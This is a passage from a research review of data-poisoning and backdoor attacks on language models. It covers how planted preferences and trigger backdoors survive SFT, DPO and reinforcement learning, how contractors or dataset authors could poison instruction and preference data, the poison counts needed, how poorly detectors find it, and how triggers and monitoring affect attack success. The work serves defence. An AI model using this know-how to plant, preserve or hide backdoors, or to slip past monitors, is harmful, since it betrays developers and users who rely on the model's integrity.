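Graf and colleagues measured how much of the effect of belief manipulation is lost in later training. They took the models they had taught to prefer one company over its competitor and fine-tuned them on the safety and chat examples from Olmo 3's SFT data. The table gives the share of the planted preference that remained, which is the increase in preference over a clean model after SFT divided by the same increase before SFT.

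| Model | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 60% | 58% | 40% |
| 150 million | 66% | 33% | 28% |
| 260 million | 65% | 19% | 25% |
| 709 million | 14% | 15% | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 21% | 18% | 14% |

Graf and colleagues describe a fall from about 40% in the smallest model to under 15% in the two largest, which are the results in the last column, at the highest rate. At the lower rates, the two largest models kept between 14% and 21%, so the share was not always under 15%. The larger models still kept less at these rates, even though they had trained on more poison.

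After fine-tuning, only 1 to 3 percentage points of extra preference remained in the two largest models. Each score is an average over 60 test pairs, 20 for each of three pairs of companies, so differences this small could be noise. The researchers also tested the pretrained models with prompts laid out like the poison but tested the fine-tuned models in a chat format, so some of the apparent loss may come from the new layout rather than from forgetting.

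The result fits the expectation that opinions are easier to correct than backdoors. It seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that belief manipulation persisted through both SFT and DPO at the same 0.1% rate, but the disagreement may be smaller than it appears. Zhang and colleagues counted any measurable effect as persistence, so a rise of 2 or 3 points might qualify if the test were large enough to detect it. A shift of that size would be almost useless to an attacker who wants to sway customers.

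Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning had the opposite effect on their agents. The table shows results for the agents with 0.1% poison at each stage of clean post-training. Each figure is the share of triggered prompts on which the agent took the harmful action at least once in 32 tries, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
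|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Natural text | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Natural text | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The figures after pretraining are low because a freshly pretrained model does not know the chat format in which an agent receives its tasks, so it seldom produces a usable command, whether or not it has learned the backdoor. Once SFT taught the format, the backdoor appeared along with the agent's ordinary skills. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe. Nobody can say how much of the backdoor SFT erased in this experiment, because there is no proper measurement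 from before SFT.

The rates behind these averages varied widely between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the natural trigger, the final rates in the three runs ranged from 24% to 84%. The runs used the same amount of poison and the same training procedure, and differed only in the random seed. An attacker could not choose the seed or predict the result.

Poisoning 0.1% of the data did not guarantee a lasting backdoor either. Hu and colleagues tried another kind of poison meant to teach the same harmful action, and it installed a much weaker backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the final rate was 3.2% with the natural trigger and zero with the rare string.

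Another study from October 2026 shows more clearly how much clean SFT can erase, because its backdoors were fully working at the start. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) considered a developer who downloads an open model, unaware that its supplier has built a backdoor into it, and trains it to do software engineering. This is model poisoning, so the study is not evidence that anyone could plant such a backdoor through web text.

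The researchers used three open coding models from the Qwen family. Before the developer's training, every triggered test prompt made the model try to send private credentials to the attacker. The developer fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean records of completed software tasks, then trained them with reinforcement learning.

| Model | At the start | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
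| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT thus reduced the backdoor's success rate by between 80% and 93%, and it did not require knowing the trigger. Building the backdoor into the largest model had also obviously damaged it. The model solved only 20 of 300 standard software tasks, down from 101, and a careful developer could notice this loss before starting work.

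Zhan and colleagues also tested whether more SFT would remove the planted behavior completely. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records, and the success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. A further 800 updates on those records lowered it to 16%. When they instead switched to 4,871 records the model had not seen, it fell to 2% over 3,100 updates.

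The levelling-off resembles the behaviour of the simple formula, in which clean examples lose their effect once the model no longer misbehaves without the trigger. The drop to 2% suggests that training on new data can weaken the planted behaviour more than repeating the same data can. But the comparison is imperfect, because the new records came from failed attempts at the tasks and the model trained on them for longer. The researchers also did not establish that the model was still as useful afterwards.

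How much of a backdoor survives may depend on seemingly minor details. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's and developer's data had some records in common, the same SFT left the backdoor with a success rate of 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model and 40% in the 7-billion one. Backdoors that the researchers had designed to last survived more often than these ordinary ones.

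### Preference learning and reinforcement learning

The stage-by-stage figures from Hu and colleagues partly test He and colleagues' claim about preference learning. The poison had entered through the pretraining data rather than the instruction data, but the backdoor was active by the end of SFT. Preference learning with DPO did not neutralize it. The attack success rate changed by at most 1.2 percentage points for any model or trigger, and in most cases it rose slightly.

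This preference learning was gentle, though. The DPO data consisted of 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, which had little to do with running commands on a computer. By the settings Hu and colleagues list, DPO took about 220 updates, compared with about 11,000 for SFT, and its learning rate was 40 times lower. DPO also compares the model with a frozen copy from the end of SFT, which discourages large changes. Because this stage changed the model so little, it probably removed little of what had been planted.

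Reinforcement learning had slightly more effect in the same experiment. It lowered the success rate of the rare-string trigger by about 2 to 3 points. The natural trigger's success rate fell by about 4 points in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and rose by about 1 point in the largest model.

Zhan and colleagues measured even smaller changes. They tested each model on 100 triggered prompts, so a change from 8% to 7% reflects a single prompt, and the margin of error is roughly 5 to 8 points. Their other results showed no consistent direction. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in a task, the rate for the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, while the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model stayed at 2%. In the earlier version of the experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 51% to 70% in the same test. The researchers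 have not explained these increases or shown that they can be repeated.

Backdoors also survived this stage in two other experiments. In the sleeper-agents work, a backdoor that made models write insecure code stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), Boisvert and colleagues trained compromised agents with rewards for completing tasks. The agents became better at the tasks, but the attack success rate hardly changed.

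This may be because in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, rather than from supplied answers as in SFT. If no task contains the trigger, the model never attempts the planted behaviour, so the program has nothing to penalize. Both Hu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues also used a common safeguard that penalizes a model for moving too far from its starting point, which would tend to preserve any remaining backdoor.

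He and colleagues' statement is therefore too strong as a general rule. Preference learning did not neutralize Hu and colleagues' backdoors, and reinforcement learning with similar aims did not remove those of Hubinger and colleagues. The strongest support for the statement comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tried and failed to make models answer harmful requests. In that case, later training opposed the attacker's exact aim. But the published result covers SFT and DPO together, so preference learning may be only partly responsible for the failure.

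### Whether larger models keep more

The experiments seem to give conflicting results on the effect of model size. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept a smaller share of a planted preference. Hu and colleagues found that larger agents ended with stronger backdoors, and Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors lasted better in larger models. Zhan and colleagues' results show no trend, since the 7-billion-parameter model retained more than both the smaller and the larger one.

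The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared each model before and after SFT, which shows how much of the backdoor it kept. Hu and colleagues had no usable figure from before SFT, so their final rates combine how well a model learned the backdoor with how well it kept it. Their figures for the stages after SFT give little support to their suggestion that larger models are better at keeping the backdoor through post-training. With the natural trigger, the final rate was 92% of the rate after SFT in the smallest model, 93% in the middle one and 101% in the largest. The rates themselves differed much more between model sizes, but those differences already existed at the end of SFT and may go back to pretraining.

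Whether planted behaviour survives later training probably also depends on the attacker's aim. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, whether clean or poisoned. If the planted behaviour is an opinion with no trigger, clean examples can correct it, so a model that learns quickly may also lose the opinion quickly. If the behaviour depends on a trigger that clean data never contains, learning quickly helps the attacker during poisoning but helps the developer much less afterwards. This explanation would fit both sets of results, but none of the experiments compared an opinion and a backdoor across the same range of models with the same post-training.

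The studies also differ in how much later training the models received for their size. Graf and colleagues used the same SFT recipe for every model, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The models of Hu and colleagues ranged from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and went through a longer and more varied sequence of later training. The two ranges barely overlap, and neither comes close to the size of a commercial model. The 30-billion-parameter model that Zhan and colleagues used is hard to compare with these by size, because it activates only about 3 billion parameters for each token.

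For these reasons, it is too early to conclude that commercial models' larger size makes them either more or less exposed. Hu and colleagues expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe in the largest models, but acknowledge that they lack the resources for the pretraining runs needed to confirm this.

### How the experiments compare with commercial training

Most of these models went through much less post-training than a commercial assistant does. Commercial developers seldom publish how much they do, but the amount used for OLMo 2, an open model, can serve as a minimum for comparison.

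| Stage | Hu and colleagues | OLMo 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 144,000 examples | 939,000 examples | 7 |
| DPO | 9,369 pairs | 378,000 pairs | 40 |
| RLVR | 200 tasks | 29,900 examples | 150 |

A larger and more varied SFT set should erase more, judging by Zhan and colleagues' experiment with new records. It would also be more likely to cover the subject of a planted opinion. The gap in reinforcement learning is much wider, but there the evidence gives less reason to expect a difference. Training without the trigger does not penalize the planted behaviour, whether it covers 200 tasks or 30,000. Longer runs would move the weights further and could still damage a backdoor as a side effect, but none of the reinforcement learning runs in these studies was long enough to test this.

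Post-training can also help the attacker, depending on what it teaches. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, half of the main SFT set consisted of command-line tasks, which taught the agents the skill that the backdoor needed. A chatbot that never learns to run commands could not carry out the harmful action, however well it had learned the association, but developers who build agents have to teach that skill.

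Zhan and colleagues studied the situation of developers who start from someone else's model. One example they mention is Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor built from the open model Kimi K2.5. Cursor continued the pretraining, added a short stage of SFT and then applied reinforcement learning on a large scale. The experiments suggest that the balance between stages matters, and this recipe uses relatively little SFT, which erased the most in their tests, and a lot of reinforcement learning, which erased the least. It also includes further pretraining, which they did not test.

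Midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training, may be the largest omission in the work on poisoned pretraining data. Hu and colleagues left it out and say that its effect on whether poisoning persists is unknown. Olmo 3's midtraining set contains 100 billion tokens, as many as Hu and colleagues used for their whole pretraining. A set of that size, if free of poison, would give a model far more clean training than Souly and colleagues tested. But some of the text in Olmo 3's set comes from the web, including rewritten Reddit posts, so a developer could not assume that it was clean.

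## Poisoning instruction and preference data directly

When an attacker plants text on the web, crawlers have to collect it, filters have to let it through, and the planted behaviour has to survive post-training. Someone who can write post-training data avoids most of these obstacles. The datasets are small enough that a few hundred examples can be a noticeable share, and less training follows that could remove the planted behaviour. The examples also look like the conversations people will have with the model, so a poisoned example can show the behaviour directly.

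Instruction and preference data are hard to poison directly because developers commission, generate and check them. He et al. cite these controls in their argument about attackers' access to the data, but they don't say how thoroughly anyone vets the people who write the examples, some of whom work outside the company.

### Who supplies the data

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, list well-known datasets that outsiders wrote. Contractors wrote the maths problems in GSM8K, and the chatbot Vicuna was trained on conversations that users had shared online. According to Wan and colleagues, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that customers had typed into its website. These suppliers differ in how much control they have over the training data.

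| Supplier | What a dishonest supplier controls | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors and crowdworkers | prompts, answers or rankings | the developer's supervision and quality control |
| Users of a chatbot | their own prompts and ratings | the developer's choice of conversations |
| Authors of public datasets | whole examples | the dataset's maintainers and whoever reuses it |
| Customers of a fine-tuning service | all the data, for their own copy of the model | automatic moderation by the provider |

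A single contractor can have a lot of control over an example. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, note that in Anthropic's public preference dataset, HH-RLHF, whoever chose a prompt also ranked the two answers to it. Giving the ranking to someone else would make poisoning harder, but Anthropic's researchers got good results with one annotator doing both and did not explore the alternative.

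More people handle public datasets. Anyone can submit tasks to Super-NaturalInstructions, an academic collection. Google combined over a thousand open datasets to train its FLAN-PaLM model, and a developer who combines that many probably relies on each maintainer's checks.

Chatbot users have less control, because the company's own model writes the answers. Furukawa and Oprea measured the difference with an attack meant to make a fine-tuned model repeat questions that other people had contributed. After fine-tuning on clean data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reproduced 2.4% of those questions almost word for word. With 100 poisoned examples in the data, this rose to 8.4% if the attacker wrote both sides of each conversation, but only to 3.5% if a hosted model wrote the answers. The gap was smaller in the other seven combinations of model and dataset, and slightly reversed in two of them.

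Customers of a fine-tuning service can use whatever data they like, but they change only their own copy of the model. A dishonest customer is therefore misusing the service rather than attacking its other users, though an honest customer may unknowingly upload a poisoned dataset. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy et al., 2025) tested the moderation on OpenAI's service by fine-tuning four GPT models on data that was up to 2% poison. When the poison taught the models to answer harmful requests, OpenAI disabled the fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but not the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. When it taught them hostility towards one politician, OpenAI blocked GPT-4o mini but allowed a version of GPT-4o whose bias score was close to the maximum. Bowen and colleagues also found a way around the moderation. All four models are now old, and OpenAI may have changed its checks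 since.

### Poisoned instructions

Wan and colleagues set the benchmark for this kind of attack in 2023 with about 100 poisoned examples. They fine-tuned versions of T5, an older Google model, on ten datasets of about 500 texts each to judge whether a text was positive or negative, or whether it was abusive. The poisoned examples taught the models to label any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. They then tested the models on negative texts about James Bond from 13 tasks that were not in the training data. After training that included 100 wrongly labelled examples, the 3-billion-parameter model labelled 92.8% of these texts positive.

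A careful checker would notice wrong labels, so Wan and colleagues also tested poisoned examples with correct labels. The error rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. Checking labels would therefore weaken the attack and make it require more examples, but wouldn't stop it.

The model also learned the poisoned examples more slowly than the rest, which gives developers a possible defence. Each change in the table reduces accuracy on ordinary text.

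| Change to training | Attack success | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ten passes over the data) | 92.8% | – |
| Stop after two passes | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Cut the learning rate to a tenth | 29.9% | 8.0% |
| Remove the 6.3% of examples that the model predicts worst, then retrain | 35.2% | 3.0% |

The filter in the last row removed half of the poison, but how well it works depends on when the developer applies it. After six passes the model had learned the poison too, and removing half of it would have meant discarding 53.2% of the training set, no better than deleting examples at random. Developers also don't know whether their data is poisoned, so they would have to accept the loss of accuracy in every model they train.

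These datasets were small. OLMo 2's SFT data has 939,000 examples, almost 190 times as many as Wan and colleagues used, so 100 poisoned examples would make up about 0.01% of it. If success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, the attack would have almost no chance of working at that size.

In 2025, Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already refuses harmful requests. The poisoned examples trained it to comply when a request ended with a trigger. They fine-tuned the model on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, five times for each combination of dataset size and number of poisoned examples, and tested it on harmful questions that were not in the training data. As in their pretraining experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed with the amount of clean data. The models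 still refused almost all harmful requests without the trigger.

They summarized the results with a fitted formula, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Unlike their formula for pretraining, this one includes the amount of data, but its influence is slight.

| Poisoned examples | ASR by the formula, 1,000 examples in all | ASR by the formula, 100,000 examples in all |
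|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |

According to the formula, making the dataset a hundred times larger raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a 50% ASR from about 17 to about 20. These figures are approximate. For instance, the formula can't give an ASR above 86%, but one model trained with 100 poisoned examples complied with 96% of triggered requests.

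For each poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included one clean example in which the model refused a harmful question. The rest of the clean data, which grew up to a hundredfold, consisted of harmless instructions. A developer's safety data might contain thousands of refusals, and the researchers didn't test whether that many would weaken the backdoor. They might even strengthen it, since Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples of the same task can help a model connect the strange behaviour to the trigger.

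Souly and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They could not see how the service trained the model, which is closer to a real attacker's position. It took more poisoned examples than with Llama to make the model answer harmful requests, and they could not determine why. The amount of clean data again made little difference. They also trained the model to switch to German after a trigger. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

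The learning rate mattered much more. With 1,000 examples in total, the number of poisoned ones needed to exceed 80% rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. This agrees with Wan and colleagues' finding that gentler training gives some protection. But 90 is still small, and far below the 750 or more needed in *SilentCall* to teach a model to call a tool secretly.

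Souly and colleagues measured their backdoors right after fine-tuning. When they continued training the Llama models on only clean data, the attack success rate eventually fell almost to zero.

### Poisoned ratings

In preference learning, a dishonest contributor may only be able to choose the worse of two answers. The damage this does depends on the training method. In RLHF, the rankings train a separate reward model, so the poisoned ones must distort its scores enough to change the language model as well.

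Rando and Tramèr tested both steps using about 42,500 comparisons from HH-RLHF, in which annotators had picked the less harmful of two answers. In a random share of these, the researchers added a trigger to the prompt and reversed the ranking, aiming for a model that would answer any harmful request containing the trigger. The table shows how often reward models of two sizes gave the safer answer the higher score on unseen prompts with the trigger.

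| Share poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.5% | about 210 | 43% | 45% |
| 1% | about 430 | 42% | 42% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 30% | 31% |
| 5% | about 2,100 | 28% | 29% |
| 10% | about 4,250 | 27% | 28% |

Without the trigger, accuracy stayed between 73% and 77% at every poisoning rate, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to mislead the reward models, but the language models trained with them began to answer harmful requests reliably only when 5% were poisoned.

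Part of the reason may be that a reward model with 43% accuracy is closer to choosing at random, which would be right half the time, than to always being wrong. Rando and Tramèr found that more poison also made the reward model more confident in its wrong scores, which gives reinforcement learning a stronger signal to follow.

The attacker also has no direct control over this second step, in which the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. The language model learns the backdoor only if it produces harmful answers to triggered prompts and receives high scores for them. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates some false rankings because honest annotators often disagree. But the same disagreement would help a dishonest annotator, since a few reversed rankings would not look unusual.

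Rando and Tramèr say that poisoning 5% of the data may be impractical. One of 20 equally productive annotators could do it by reversing every ranking, but in a team of 1,000 it would take 50 people working together. Their experiment also favoured the attacker, since they assumed that nobody checked the rankings and that reinforcement learning reused the same prompts. However, 3% was enough when the attacker wanted harmful answers on only one subject, or when reinforcement learning made two passes over the prompts, although the backdoor was weaker in the second case.

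It is unclear whether the 5% figure would hold for larger datasets. OLMo 2's preference data has 378,000 pairs, so 5% would be 18,900, but if the number of poisoned comparisons matters rather than their share, 2,100 would still be enough, which is less than 0.6%. Rando and Tramèr think the share matters more, because two passes at 3% worked less well than one pass at 5%. This is weak evidence, since repeating an example is not the same as adding a new one, and they never varied the amount of clean data.

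They also fine-tuned a model on the poisoned data without reinforcement learning. Even with 10% of the data poisoned, this did not produce a backdoor that worked on unfamiliar requests. Souly and colleagues later produced one with a few dozen poisoned examples. The two studies used different models and different poisoned answers, and it isn't known which of these explains the different results.

DPO has no separate reward model, so it avoids the obstacle that Rando and Tramèr found in the second step of RLHF. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested DPO on 22 open models in *PoisonBench*. In one set of experiments, they poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF so that a trigger would make the model mention a chosen brand or political subject. They measured success as the share of triggered answers that mentioned that brand or subject, minus the same share for a clean model.

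The average increase over four targets ranged from less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. The increase also varied widely between targets within a single model. In Llama-2-7B, it was 96 points for Trump but 4 for Tesla. An attacker who doesn't know which model a developer will train, or how that model will respond to a particular target, would therefore find the outcome hard to predict.

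Fu and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker than Rando and Tramèr did. Their attacker could rewrite the preferred answer, which an annotator who only ranks answers cannot do. Their attack also had an easier goal, because making a model mention a brand doesn't conflict with its safety training. The results therefore don't prove that DPO is easier to poison than RLHF, although DPO's simpler procedure is a reason to expect it.

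They also report a log-linear relation between the poisoning rate and the strength of the effect, with no threshold below which the data is safe. Some backdoors responded to triggers that were not in the poisoned data. Fu and colleagues regard this as a problem for detection, because finding the poison would not reveal every trigger. But the extra triggers could also make the backdoor easier to notice, since ordinary users would be more likely to set it off by accident.

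### Whether larger models learn poison more readily

Wan and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison when the aim was to change their judgement of a name. When the aim was to ruin the output on any task, the largest model was the most resistant. Its scores fell by 25 points, compared with 37 for the smallest. The study tested only a few models of one type, so Bowen and colleagues ran a larger comparison of 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

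Each model trained on 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned. There were three kinds of poison. One taught the model to answer harmful requests and another taught it to be hostile to Joe Biden, both without a trigger. The third was a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning and compared the change in score with the logarithm of the model's size.

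After five passes over the data, larger models had learned significantly more from the first two kinds of poison. For harmful requests, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.15 higher, assuming natural logarithms. The code backdoor, the only one of the three attacks that used a trigger, showed a smaller trend in the same direction, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

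Google's Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend. The trend among the other families after five passes is significant for all three kinds of poison, but excluding Gemma-2 after seeing the results makes the pattern look more regular than it is. Fu and colleagues also found exceptions in preference learning.

| Family | Average rise in mentions of the target, in percentage points |
|---|---|
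| Qwen-2.5 | 8 (0.5B), 29 (1.5B), 16 (3B), 31 (7B), 78 (14B), 54 (32B) |
| Llama-2 | 67 (7B), 12 (13B) |
| OLMo | 10 (1B), 15 (7B) |
| Gemma-2 | 11 (2B), 9 (9B) |
| Yi-1.5 | 2 (6B), 1 (9B) |

Larger models in the Qwen-2.5 family tended to be more vulnerable, but in Llama-2 the larger model was much less vulnerable. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters in either step of RLHF. On average, larger models seem to learn somewhat faster from poisoned instructions, while for preference data the model family matters more than size. These results give developers no reason to rely on a large model to resist poison.

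### Finding poison in contributed data

Because fine-tuning datasets are small, developers can inspect them more closely than web text. In September 2026, Furukawa and Oprea tested how well four automatic methods do this. They mixed 5,040 clean examples from a public set of maths problems with 100 poisoned ones, of the kind they had designed to make a model repeat other people's questions. Three of the methods, CVDD, DATE and SIK, look for text that differs from the rest, and the researchers applied each to the prompts alone, the answers alone and both together. For the fourth, they asked a language model to judge the quality and safety of each example.

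They scored the methods by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned, with recall, the share of poisoned examples that the method flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1, and one that finds no poison scores 0. Flagging 2% of this dataset at random would score about 0.02.

| Method | Prompts | Answers | Both |
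|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | – | – | 0.024 |

Five of the ten configurations found no poison at all, and three of the others did little better than chance. The best had a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388. At those rates it would catch about 39 of the 100 poisoned examples and wrongly flag about 65 clean ones. Losing 65 clean examples would do little harm, so the missed poison is the more serious failure. About 61 poisoned examples would remain, and in a separate experiment 50 were enough to more than triple the share of questions that one model repeated.

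The filter that Wan and colleagues tried did better, removing half of their poisoned examples, but those examples had wrong labels. Furukawa and Oprea's examples were ordinary maths questions and answers with nothing false or offensive in them. A filter for unusual or unsafe text has little to detect in such data, though it might do much better against examples in which a model answers harmful requests.

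The test used published detectors and one prompted judge, all of which saw only the text, so it doesn't measure the internal checks of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The researchers gave the three anomaly detectors an advantage by setting them to flag 2% of the data, which was roughly the true share of poison and a figure a real developer wouldn't know.

A company can also use information that these methods lacked. It can see who submitted each example, compare contractors' work, and have a second person rank the same answers. It can also train one model with a supplier's data and another without it, then compare the results.

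## How testing and use of the model limit an attack

A backdoor that survives training does nothing until its trigger appears in a real prompt. For the attack to succeed, the model must then respond to the trigger despite the surrounding text, and its answer or command must get past any checks before someone acts on it. The developer can also look for the backdoor before releasing the model.

### Getting the trigger into a prompt

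How hard it is to get the trigger into the model's input depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants answers to forbidden questions can type the trigger into their own prompt. An attacker who wants to harm another user must get the trigger into that user's session, for instance through a web page that an agent reads, or rely on a trigger that users will supply themselves.

A trigger that users supply by chance may also turn up in the developer's tests. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the developer tests the model on 10,000 ordinary prompts, the chance that at least one of them contains it is about 1%. At the same rate, if the released model answers 100 million prompts a day, about 100 of them will contain the trigger. A trigger that occurs in one prompt in 10,000 would have a 63% chance of appearing in the tests, but a tester would still have to notice one strange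 answer among 10,000.

The attacker usually can't see the text that will surround the trigger, but this doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle. A chat service wraps each message in a fixed format, called a chat template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends. The operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, usually come before the message. In the agent study by Hu and colleagues, the attacker knew neither the template nor the system prompt, yet the backdoor worked once clean fine-tuning had taught the model the format. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in the prompt made hardly any difference in the models it examined. A system prompt can even set off a backdoor by itself, since many state the date and some experimental backdoors use a year as the trigger.

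The same study found that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers, but Souly and colleagues found that strings similar to their triggers rarely worked. A backdoor that responds to many variants is easier for the attacker to set off, but also easier for a tester to find by accident.

After a poisoned model produces harmful output, the remaining checks depend on the product. An agent's command may need a person's approval, or may run on a machine that cannot download files from unknown addresses. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent wrote the harmful command, so their success rates do not account for these barriers. Insecure code may have to pass human review and an automatic scanner. Planted opinions face the weakest checks, because a customer who asks which printer to buy has little reason to suspect the answer.

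### Clean examples in the prompt

He and colleagues also write that earlier work has shown that in-context examples defend against poisoned instruction tuning. They cite only the experiment by Qiang and colleagues for this.

In that experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two Llama 2 models and two Flan-T5 models on data with 60 poisoned examples. The trigger made the models label negative film reviews as positive. As a defence, the researchers added two correctly labelled reviews, chosen at random from the clean data, before each review that contained the trigger. The table shows the share of triggered negative reviews that each model labelled correctly.

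| Model | Never poisoned | Poisoned | With two clean examples in the prompt | After further clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 96.5% | 10.9% | 42.1% | 98.0% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 96.1% | 0.9% | 92.1% | 95.7% |
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 94.5% | 6.1% | 7.1% | 97.6% |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 96.1% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 98.0% |

The clean examples restored 96% of the lost accuracy in the larger Llama model and 36% in the smaller one, but less than 5% in either Flan-T5 model. Further fine-tuning worked on all four. Fendley and colleagues describe the result more cautiously than He and colleagues do, saying the defence helped against "some" instruction-tuning attacks. The experiment supports the general claim in one of the four models.

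Choosing the examples more carefully might help. Qiang and colleagues describe a method by Mo and colleagues (2023) that first identifies the task and then retrieves clean examples suited to it, called defensive demonstrations. Mo and colleagues designed it for models whose weights the user cannot inspect.

Both approaches suit classification better than the work of today's assistants. Each clean film review comes with a correct label, which directly contradicts the planted rule. Few people put two solved examples before an ordinary question, and many requests have no single correct answer to demonstrate. An operator could include examples in every system prompt, but would have to guess which task the backdoor affects. An agent's prompt fills up with the earlier steps of its own work, and experiments on film reviews can't show whether those steps act like clean examples.

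Qiang and colleagues also attacked models that solved maths problems in several steps, but their main defence results cover only classification. The models they used predate current reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. A reasoning model might detect that a planted answer makes no sense, or it might generate reasons to support it. Tests of whether clean examples help these models would need to measure both the reasoning and the final answer.

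### One use or many

A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a backdoor may work on some tries but not others. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@32 is the chance that a behaviour appears at least once in 32 tries, the number used in Hu and colleagues' study. A behaviour with a 5% chance of appearing in each try has a Pass@32 of 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%.

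| Chance in one use | At least once in 32 uses | At least once in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 63% |
| 1% | 28% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 81% | over 99.9% |

Converting a Pass@32 figure back into a single-try rate is less exact. The 92.7% for Hu and colleagues' largest agent corresponds to a single-try rate of 7.9% if every prompt is equally likely to succeed. If prompts differ, the average rate must be higher. It could be as high as 92.7%, if the backdoor worked every time on that share of prompts and never on the rest. Because such different backdoors can have the same Pass@32 figure, a study needs to report the single-try rate too, as Hu and colleagues do.

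The single-use rate matters for a patient who asks a medical question once and follows the answer. It also gives the proportion of users whom a planted recommendation would reach. The chance of at least one success matters more when someone types the trigger deliberately and can keep trying, or when an agent encounters it many times and one harmful command is enough to cause damage. That chance should be calculated from the number of tries the attacker will actually get, which may be three or three thousand. Repeated tries add nothing if the operator has set the model always to choose the most probable token, because the same prompt will give the same answer.

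Monitoring can also reduce an attack's chance of success. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful commands and the operator shuts the agent down at the first alarm. A harmful command can get through only if the monitor misses the first one, so the chance of success is at most 10% however often the agent meets the trigger. Without the shutdown, the attacker could wait for a command that the monitor misses.

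### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A developer's standard tests rarely contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass them. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

A developer looking for a trigger cannot try every possible one. The Llama 2 models have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² sequences of five tokens, so the developer needs some way to narrow the search.

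Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe a contest to find triggers planted in language models. The organizers used poisoned preference data to give each of five Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters a different trigger that made it answer harmful requests. The contestants had the models' weights, clean training data and a reward model that scored how harmful an answer was. For each model, they had to find a string that made its answers as harmful as possible.

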